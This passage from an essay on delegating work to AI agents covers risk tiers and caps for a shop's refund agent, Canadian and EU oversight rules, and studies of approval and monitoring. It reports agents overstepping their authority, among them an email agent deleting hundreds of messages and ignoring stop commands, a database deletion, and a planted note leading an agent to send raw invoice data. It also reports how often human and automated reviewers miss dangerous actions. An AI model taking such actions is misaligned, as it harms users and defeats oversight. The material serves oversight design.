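| Largest effect of one error | Easy to notice and undo | Hard to notice or hard to undo | Hard to notice and hard to undo |
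|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Moderate | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Grave | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |

In Tier 1 the agent acts alone and the system logs what it does. In Tier 2 it also acts alone, but within caps and with regular checks of a sample. In Tier 3 it prepares the action and an employee decides. In Tier 4 it has no access. Applied to the agent's work, the matrix gives:

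| Action | Largest effect of one error | Can the shop notice and undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the logged-in customer's order | Small: the model's provider sees that customer's data | Notice, but not undo | 1 |
| Send a standard confirmation of a refund | Small: a confusing message | Notice, but not unsend | 1 |
| Pay a first refund on an order, up to 100 dollars | Small: the shop loses up to 100 dollars | Hard on both counts | 2 |
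| Pay a larger refund, or a second one on the same order | Moderate: a larger loss, or repeated fraud | Hard on both counts | 3 |
| Write a customer a free-form email | Moderate: an admission of fault or a costly promise | Notice, but not unsend | 3 |
| Refuse a claim | Moderate: a customer loses money they are owed | Undo, but hard to notice | 3 |
| Open or send another customer's details | Grave: an address reaches someone dangerous | Can't undo | 4 |

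The agent's high security rating came largely from the last row of the table. Once the order system rejects any lookup outside the logged-in customer's account, that rating no longer has to restrict everything else the agent does. The table also separates two kinds of email that use the same tool. A standard confirmation has fixed wording, so the agent has nothing to decide, but in a free-form email it could promise a new lamp.

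The tiers save most of the work the shop wanted to save. If an employee spent three minutes approving each of the 333 daily refunds, this would take almost 17 hours a day. Suppose Tier 3 covers 17 refusals, 20 free-form emails and 10 large or repeated refunds a day, and an employee also checks 30 ordinary refunds. At three minutes each, these 77 items would take just under four hours.

Another shop could reasonably rate these effects differently. A large chain might treat a 500-dollar loss as small, and a shop that sells medical equipment might treat a delayed refund as serious for some customers. The results also depend on the limits that keep each effect small. If the login check stopped working, looking up an order would move from Tier 1 to Tier 4.

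### Why small permitted actions also need a total cap

The matrix assesses one action at a time, so it doesn't account for how small risks add up. If the agent paid the maximum on each of its 10,000 monthly refunds, the shop would pay out a million dollars, yet every refund would stay in Tier 2. Confidence thresholds have the same weakness. If each refund is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refund among 333 in a day is about 96%.

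*Toward a Science of Intent* therefore adds a condition for sequences. A series of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ is within the agent's authority only if

$$a_j \in D_j \ \text{ for every } j, \quad \text{and} \quad G(a_1, \dots, a_k) \text{ holds},$$

where $D_j$ is the set of actions the agent may take alone at step $j$, and $G$ contains the rules for the sequence as a whole. These can cover the order of the steps, the total risk and the separation of duties. For example, an organisation may let someone draft payment instructions and let them approve payments, but not let them do both for the same payment.

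The shop needs a rule like this if its agent can both mark a lamp as returned and pay refunds for returned lamps. Each action might be acceptable alone, but together they would let the agent create the evidence for a refund that it then pays. The shop can prevent this by allowing only the warehouse to record returns.

It also needs caps on amounts and numbers, because each cap leaves a gap that the next one has to cover:

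| Cap | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars per refund | One large payment | Many payments for the same lamp |
| One refund per order without approval | Repeated refunds for the same lamp | A false claim on every order |
| Three refunds per customer per month | A customer who claims for everything | One person with many accounts |
| 15,000 dollars in unreviewed refunds | A runaway fault or a wave of false claims | Small losses spread over many days |

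The last cap has to cover all the shop's agents together. If the shop later runs three agents, each with its own cap of 15,000 dollars, a fault they share could cost it 45,000 dollars.

A total cap can also hurt honest customers. Normal refunds total about $13,300 a day, so a 15% rise after a holiday would reach the cap without any fault or fraud. Someone could also submit false claims to use up the cap. When the agent reaches the cap, further refund requests should go to an employee instead of being refused.

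A patient fraudster could stay below the cap by taking 1,500 dollars a day, or 45,000 dollars a month. Lowering the cap enough to prevent this would stop the agent on most ordinary days. The daily sample is a better defence. If the false claims were for 40 dollars each, they would make up about a tenth of all refunds. The sample would then almost always include at least one, and the employee might recognise it as false.

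## How controls become more visible as delegation grows

When employees paid the shop's refunds themselves, they saw every complaint and every amount. Under the matrix, the agent pays most of the 333 daily refunds alone, and nobody sees them unless the shop arranges it. People who do a job also supervise it as they go, so an organisation that delegates the job has to replace that supervision deliberately.

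A control is visible when the people who rely on it, or whom the AI component affects, can see that it exists and that it works. Showing that a control exists is much easier than showing that it works. If a shop states on its website that employees check refunds, customers learn that there is a check, but someone has to look at the results to find out whether it catches anything.

### Who should see what

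The people with an interest in these controls need different information. The user works with the component at the moment it acts, and the operator keeps it running. Managers and auditors decide whether the organisation should go on delegating. The people affected may never deal with any of them, and the public may care how the organisation treats those people. A reasonable division might look like this:

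| Who | Low delegation: the component suggests and a person acts | Middle: it acts within caps and people check a sample | High: it takes consequential actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Which text came from AI, and its sources | What the component did, how to undo it, and a preview of anything that needs approval | The current limits, alerts about unusual actions, and a way to stop it |
| Operator | Errors and usage | A log of every action, and any cap or check that fails | Live alerts, and proof that the stop control works |
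| Managers and auditors | That the component exists and who answers for it | The written limits, their expiry date and the results of the sample | Independent reviews, incidents, recovery tests and senior sign-off |
| People affected | That AI plays a part, if the result matters to them | How to reach a person | Reasons for the decision, and how to contest it before it does lasting harm |
| Public | Usually nothing | A general description, if a public body runs it | A published assessment and a record of serious incidents |

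As delegation grows, controls become more visible mostly to people who had little reason to look before, such as auditors. The user already reads every draft when delegation is low. As it increases, alerts and a stop control become more useful to the user than a view of every action, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

In the shop, one person might be user, operator and manager at once. That person still needs the daily sample and the payment records, because memory is less reliable. Customers need less information, and a line in each refund email could tell them that an automated system handled the claim and that an employee will receive any reply. The shop owes the public very little information, but a government department that used a similar agent to decide on benefits would owe much more, because applicants can't apply elsewhere.

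What affected people can see should depend on the consequences for them as well as on the degree of delegation. An agent that runs unattended in a sandbox affects nobody outside it, so a public notice would achieve nothing. A credit score is formally only advice, but if lenders follow it almost automatically, a rejected applicant has good reason to want an explanation.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets out in detail which controls a government must show, and to whom. It binds federal departments that use software to make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when a system only assists an officer who makes the final decision.

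The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on June 24, 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the aims. The table below follows the draft amendment in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the adopted wording may differ in places.

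| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of the decision | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Probably reversible | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Duration | Brief | Short-term | Potentially ongoing | Perpetual |
| Notice beforehand | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Also directs people to the published explanation | As Level III |
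| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | As Level I | Also its technical aspects, at regular intervals | As Level III |
| Final decision | The system may decide, but people can override it | As Level I | A person decides | A person decides |
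| Sign-off | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Different controls tighten at different levels. Outside review and reasons for individual decisions begin at Level II, and a person has to make the final decision from Level III. Level IV adds only a second expert and the Treasury Board's approval, so someone facing an irreversible decision gets the same kind of explanation as someone facing a reversible one.

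A weakness of the directive is that it provides individual explanations after the decision. A person whose benefit stops for a month can use the explanation to get it restored, but if the harm is permanent, the explanation comes too late to prevent it. The human decision at Level IV may help, but the person affected would be better off seeing the reasons while the outcome could still change.

The level descriptions refer to reversibility and duration, but the total questionnaire score determines a system's level. A system that makes a few irreversible decisions could therefore still end up in Level II.

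The earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, required no notice or training at Level I and no sign-off at Levels I and II. The draft added all three requirements but dropped one for departments to release custom source code that the government owns. A notice would help most applicants more than source code would, but outside researchers might prefer the code, so a revision can make a system more visible to some people and less visible to others.

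Peer review is the most demanding of the published controls. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer normally needs at least five years of relevant experience, and the work may take one to three months. The reviewer first checks whether the department assigned the right level. If the answers contain discrepancies, the review stops until the department addresses them. At Level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

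The department publishes the review before the system goes live, so outsiders can read the criticism before the system affects anyone. But the department also chooses the reviewers and may pay them, and the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. It recommends choosing experts from outside the department and advises against having two departments review each other.

The published assessments give fairly little detail. One from the Government of Canada for a Level II system lists a raw impact score of 54, a mitigation score of 38, a final score of 46 and the controls required at that level. A reader can learn what the department must do but not how often the system errs. The draft would have departments record complaints and each time a person overrides the system. Publishing those numbers would reveal more than the scores do, although a low override rate could mean either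 that the system is accurate or that officers rarely check its output closely.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the EU's AI Act is essentially product safety law, with requirements that become stricter as risk rises. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies what the organisation using it must do.

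As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Nearly all of this visibility is for the supervisor. Other articles cover notice and explanation for the people affected. Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

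Suppose one hiring system ranks applications for a recruiter to read, and another rejects the weakest half itself. A recruiter using the first system sees every application and mainly needs to know why the system ranked them as it did. A recruiter using the second never sees the rejected half, so proportionate oversight might require reviewing a sample of the rejected applications and waiting before sending the rejections, even if both systems use the same model.

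Article 14 doesn't prescribe such measures. Compliance with Canada's table is easier to check, because whether two experts reviewed a system is a matter of fact. Article 14 can adapt better to unusual systems, but it lets providers judge how much oversight is proportionate, and they have an interest in deciding that a little is enough.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by involving a person, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes. An exemption depends on conditions such as the system performing only a narrow procedural task, and human involvement may help show that a condition applies.

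Regulators also want the oversight to have some effect. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch privacy regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draws on Article 14 to describe human involvement as protection against the negative effects of algorithmic decisions. *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), from the EDPS, which supervises privacy in the EU's own institutions, calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where automated decision-making (ADM) is likely to pose a high risk. It adds that the effect depends heavily on how organisations design and carry out the oversight.

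Cutter's *Explain Yourself* notes that EU privacy law's requirements for human review can be difficult to meet in practice. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change an automated decision and must consider all the relevant data, but organisations often buy automated systems to save the time and expertise this takes.

Because of this year's postponement, Article 14 doesn't bind anyone until December 2027.

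### Records of what an organisation has delegated

Managers and auditors can't inspect a delegation that nobody has written down. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes teams that would have to work out what their AI may do from tool settings, operating procedures and the memory of whoever set it up. It cites a survey by the security training provider SANS in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and another 39% said they used it informally, with no policy.

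Zeltser's remedy is a table with one row per workflow, covering every workflow in which a mistake by the AI would be costly or hard to reverse. Security teams are the intended users, but Zeltser notes that the same columns suit an agent that pays invoices. The shop's row might look like this:

| Column | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Customer refunds |
| Autonomy | Pays a first refund of up to 100 dollars alone, drafts free-form emails for approval, and never opens another customer's records |
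| Accountable person | The head of customer service, by name |
| Gate | An employee approves larger or repeated refunds and decides all refusals |
| Residual risk | False claims, within a cap of 15,000 dollars in unreviewed refunds |
| Reevaluation trigger | A new model, a new tool or a failed daily comparison; expires March 31, 2027 |

The name shows where to send customers' complaints and auditors' questions. The expiry date limits how long a permission can outlast its purpose. If a grant lasts six months and the need for it ends at a random point in that period, the unnecessary permission remains for three months on average, whereas without an expiry date it would remain until someone noticed it.

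An expiry date in a table doesn't remove access by itself. Zeltser wants every row enforced, either by the tools' permission settings or by a manual check where the tools can't do it. The shop could give the agent's credential the same expiry date as the row, so the agent would stop if no one renewed it. A warning two weeks earlier would make refunds less likely to stop during a holiday. Someone could still renew the row without reading it, so the renewal should at least require the latest sample results.

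The matrix also depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. Zeltser's main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. Zeltser holds that the agent can safely read every mailbox, but that a wrong deletion could destroy a legitimate message. Reading also carries risk, because attackers write the phishing messages and the agent reads them alongside everyone's private email. Exposure to untrusted input and access to private data are two of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and the agent has both before it deletes anything, so reading should have its own entry under residual risk.

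*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a longer record for the people who build such systems. Before writing it, a team must justify using an agent at all, partly by committing to a measurable benefit. A hospital might require an agent to cut discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed agent for reviewing code isn't justified, because its task is predictable enough for a simpler system.

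If the agent passes, the team writes a delegation policy with six parts. For the agent that prepares patients to leave hospital, it might contain:

| Part | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent has succeeded once it has resolved or escalated every medication discrepancy and a clinician has signed off. It stops if chart data stay missing for two hours. |
| Authority | It reads charts alone and drafts instructions for a clinician. It may never sign discharge orders or send instructions to patients. |
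| Information and memory | It deletes the patient's details when the episode closes and keeps only anonymised patterns. |
| Coordination | It passes conflicts between its sub-agents to a clinician. |
| Assurance | It logs every access to data. Testers plant hostile instructions in discharge notes. |
| Evolution | After a change of model, the team repeats the tests of limits and escalation. |

The stopping conditions are a useful addition to Zeltser's columns. Arora and colleagues observe that "keep trying" is a decision about what the system should do, and that leaving out this decision is a common cause of runaway behaviour. The detail needed depends on the risk, so an internal coding tool needs only basic limits.

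One of their rules seems too broad. They would reject an agent wherever actions are irreversible or high-stakes, which would appear to rule out their own hospital agent. That agent passes because a clinician has to complete the dangerous steps, so the rule makes more sense if it covers only actions an agent can complete alone.

Arora and colleagues developed the policy in consultation with two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it in real use. They show that such records are rarely public, citing an index of 30 deployed agents in which 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. They note that developers may have run tests without publishing them.

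### What software developers want to see

Software developers have more experience than most people of working with agents, and they answer for the results. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore considered them a good source of guidelines on what to delegate. For *What Should I Do?*, the researchers asked developers at Microsoft in 2025 where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. They derived 35 guidelines from 860 valid responses.

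They then waited a year to see whether the guidelines would survive changes in the technology. In August and September 2026, 258 other developers rated them, 217 from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and 41 from the drug company Pfizer. The developers were asked whether each guideline was clear, whether it applied to their work and whether they wanted to adopt it. They could answer yes or no to each question, or "unsure" to the last two. Leaving out the unsure answers, 89% of ratings favoured adoption.

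| What the guideline demands | Wanted to adopt it |
|---|---|
| AI cites evidence and states its assumptions and uncertainty | 99% |
| AI asks for clarification instead of guessing | 98% |
| AI makes changes in small steps and holds consequential ones for sign-off | 94% |
| AI shows a readable comparison before it changes infrastructure | 94% |
| AI keeps changes to work items easy to review and undo | 92% |
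| AI never changes live systems or access controls on its own | 86% |
| AI never certifies the quality of its own output | 83% |
| AI labels its contributions | 81% |
| AI never sends consequential messages to stakeholders without approval | 62% |

To endorse a guideline, participants had to agree with every part of it, and the guideline behind the last figure also recommends using AI to automate routine communication. Some participants may have rejected it because they wanted AI to do less, not because they wanted it to send important messages unsupervised.

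Developers wanted evidence that helps them check AI's work more than labels that tell others where AI contributed. The study can't show why, but incentives may explain the difference. A citation saves the developer time, while a label mainly helps a colleague or customer and may prompt awkward questions. If that explanation is right, organisations can expect users to ask for information that helps them check AI's work, but will have to require labels that inform others.

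Some participants also distinguished instructions from enforcement. One wanted "intentional human gates, enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A hook is code that runs automatically at a set point and can block an action. Another participant had a second model review changes before the team did. Choudhuri and colleagues consider it an open question whether such measures will be enough, given how much AI-written code now needs review.

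The answers record what developers say they want, and some developers may endorse guidelines they wouldn't follow under a deadline. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and of five other companies approached, only Pfizer took part. The study didn't measure whether following the guidelines reduces errors.

### When more visibility doesn't make things safer

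People may ignore the extra information. If the shop sent an employee a notice about each of its 333 daily refunds, and 1% of refunds were wrong, about 330 of the notices would be about correct refunds. The employee would probably stop reading them. Feng and colleagues had a similar concern, that users would approve actions without checking them.

This is a good argument against notifying everyone of everything, but a weaker one against visible controls. The shop could send notices only about the ten large or repeated refunds a day and leave ordinary ones to the random sample. Canada similarly gives individual reasons only to people whom a department has refused or subjected to regulatory action, who have the most use for them.

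In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must be able to understand which of their data an automated decision used, and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't a sufficient explanation. It might be better to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, a lender could tell a rejected borrower that an income 200 euros higher would have been enough.

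Disclosure can also help attackers. If the shop announced that it checks only refunds above 50 dollars, dishonest customers would claim 49. But some controls work just as well when everyone knows about them. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. The shop's login check meets that standard, and so does a random sample of refunds if nobody can predict which ones it will include.

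The shop can therefore tell customers that it checks refunds at random but disclose its fraud thresholds only to employees and auditors. Canada's peer review similarly lets a department publish a plain-language summary, with a justification, if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. But outsiders then have to trust the summary, and a department could cite security to hide an embarrassing finding. Two independent reviewers with access to the full report would make such a finding harder to hide.

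A more serious objection is that paperwork can replace safety. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares impact assessments in fields such as the environment and privacy, warns that relying on self-assessment and narrow technical metrics can leave harms unmeasured and people unable to contest them. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on Canada's directive said that officials implementing it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. A department could therefore complete every document without knowing whether the result was good enough.

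AlgorithmWatch (2021), a group that studies automated decisions in the public sector, considers transparency necessary for ethical conduct but not sufficient. That seems right for outsiders, who can't object to a system they have never heard of. The argument is less convincing as a defence of any particular document. A completed form shows that someone filled it in, just as the backup monitors in Ferris and Bonilla's study showed that intermediate steps had happened.

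An organisation can reduce this problem by recording tests of its controls alongside their descriptions. The shop could slip ten deliberately wrong refunds into the daily samples over a few months and record how many the employee catches. If the employee caught seven, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35% and 93%, but an auditor would still learn more from that result than from a statement that an employee reviews refunds.

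Evidence that greater visibility reduces harm is missing. Canada's directive has applied to new systems since 2020, but neither its text nor the guidance on it reports whether departments that publish more make fewer harmful errors. If the adopted text of the 2025 amendment follows the draft, Level I systems that once needed no notice now need one, and researchers could compare complaints before and after the change. But complaints might rise simply because more people know that a machine was involved and where to object.

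## Whether human approval and set limits work

The shop's software rejects refunds above 100 dollars, and an employee decides on refusals, free-form emails and large or repeated refunds. The shop needs evidence that both controls work, because the software may fail to enforce a limit and an employee may approve a bad action.

### A limit in the instructions

In February 2026, an email agent called OpenClaw began deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, a Fortune article. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

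In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses an agent's earlier history to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction to wait. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she told the agent three times to stop, but it carried on. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her trial was sensible, but it couldn't reveal a fault that only a large inbox triggers.

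The only thing preventing a deletion was a sentence that the model had to remember and follow. PocketOS had a similar sentence in its agent's instructions before the agent deleted its database. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's memory:

| | Limit stated in instructions | Limit enforced by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Don't delete anything until I say so" | The email service rejects deletions without a recorded approval |
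| What it depends on | The model remembers the sentence and interprets it as intended | The check covers every route to the action |
| How it can fail | The text drops out of the history, or the model reads it loosely | Someone sets it too wide, or the agent finds another credential |
| What it suits | Matters of judgement, such as tone | Amounts, recipients and deletions |

The same distinction applies to stopping an agent. A message telling the agent to stop is another instruction that the model may not follow, while withdrawing its access to the inbox works either way. Yue could also have given the agent permission to read messages but not delete them, since she only wanted suggestions.

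### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how well agents stay within the authority that a user's instructions give them. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. The researchers adapted these into a total of 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. An "authorization contract" defines each task:

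$$A = (I, C, O)$$

An agent can complete a task and still exceed its authority, which it does if it takes any action the user has not authorised. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 configurations. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. Of the runs in which agents completed the task, 19.1% also included a forbidden action, so completion did not indicate good behaviour.

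| Comparison | Share of runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Forbidden action does direct harm or doesn't | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions possible in the test environment to see whether agents would hold back without being blocked. The 19.2% therefore measures restraint, not the strength of any access control. The materials also didn't warn agents against the forbidden actions, so they had to infer much of the boundary from the request. An explicit prohibition might work better, though Yue's experience shows that it can also fail.

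Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. This overstates the risk in everyday work, because they built the tasks from known failures and included something in each that might tempt or mislead the agent. But they looked only for the actions listed in each contract, so they may have missed other violations.

More reasoning made little difference overall because the models' rates moved in opposite directions. At high effort, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A company therefore can't assume that paying for more reasoning will keep its agent within bounds.

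The comparison by harm used 91 matched pairs of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. Agents don't seem to become much more careful when a forbidden action would do damage. The shop shouldn't expect its agent to protect a customer's address better than a trivial detail, so the address needs an enforced limit.

Ordinary pressures caused more violations than planted instructions did. One such pressure was a proper procedure that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Another was a large amount of material that could bury an early detail defining the boundary, much as in Yue's inbox. Defences against attackers therefore address only part of the problem.

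Agents that consulted the user had a lower violation rate, but this association doesn't establish that asking prevented violations. The agents chose when to ask, and a task with an obvious boundary may both prompt a question and be easier to handle correctly. An agent that doesn't notice the boundary neither asks nor holds back. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, but those adjustments don't remove differences between individual tasks. The timing also fits poorly with a causal explanation. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked something and exceeded its authority, the agent asked nothing until after the first violation.

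In these tests, a model played the user. It always replied, and it was given the boundary and told to refuse anything outside it. Real users may be busy or inconsistent. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would need to randomly assign agents to ask or not ask, and have real people answer.

The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, and 63.6% of agent-task pairs succeeded all three times. If failures had been spread randomly across all runs, about 43% of pairs would have succeeded all three times. The failures are therefore concentrated in particular combinations of agent and task, so repeated tests can help an organisation find the tasks its agent handles badly.

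### When users write the rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of deciding on exceptions to a limit. In August 2026, 113 American adults who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

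One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

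| | Approve every action | Model filters first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when participants were asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, participants with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-filtered group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went through in all three groups.

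The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule on private information would have stopped both attempts to read it without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

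Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules covered, so the approval rates compare somewhat different situations. But that can't explain the whole result, because their share of overreach blocked was still the lowest even counting everything that "never" rules stopped. Yan also recruited some of the last group separately, after the random assignment had ended. The result was similar among the participants recruited before then, although only 16 of them had written rules.

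Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and a user who agrees to a harmless call has arguably authorised it. If that call is excluded, people who were asked to approve every action blocked about 68% of the overreach. The day was also simulated, so nobody risked their own money or messages. Even so, the study is a warning about the shop's Tier 3, an "ask" rule, because how much the rule prevents depends on the employee's judgement.

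### What the approver can see

Some harmful actions look innocent because the harm depends on an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

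They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
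| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the action's effect, for example by stating that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was about 8 points lower than with the log, with a plausible range from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen.

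Approval screens in real products often resemble the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 (including some of the same reports), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script can look routine even if the script deletes files.

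*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop". An employee who reads only the agent's summary of a complaint cannot do this. The shop's approval screen should show the customer's message, the photo of the lamp and the payment service's record of earlier refunds, none of which the agent wrote.

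Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software as an automatic block, with no person involved. For one agent, it cut the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. None of the screens achieved nearly as large a reduction, but the tests differed too much for a direct comparison. The monitor also needs a complete record of where each file's contents came from.

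### What people approve in everyday use

Usage data can show how people respond to permission prompts, but not whether their decisions were right. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

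Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but someone who has turned off the prompts has few ways to correct an agent other than interrupting it. They also have to interrupt in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The latter, an August announcement, also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is part of why Anthropic suspects that many approve permission prompts by reflex. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. If 97% of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so the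 approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review.

A separate experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They stopped the command in 13.6% of cases. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

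Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Their low catch rate may therefore exaggerate the problem, but the true rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look reliable.

Using the human testers and the automated reviewer together would have added little protection. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if the two reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated. People and the model seem to have trouble with some of the same commands, so a second reviewer may add less protection than we would expect from the separate catch rates.

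In an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user's request to clean up proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Willison points out that a reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through.

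Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice can make sense despite a catch rate of 13.6% if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate.

### When a review is worth its cost

These detection rates can go into the earlier comparison between acting alone and asking a person. With an error probability $p$, harm $H$, detection rate $d$ and review cost $c$, a review pays when

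$$p \times H \times d > c.$$

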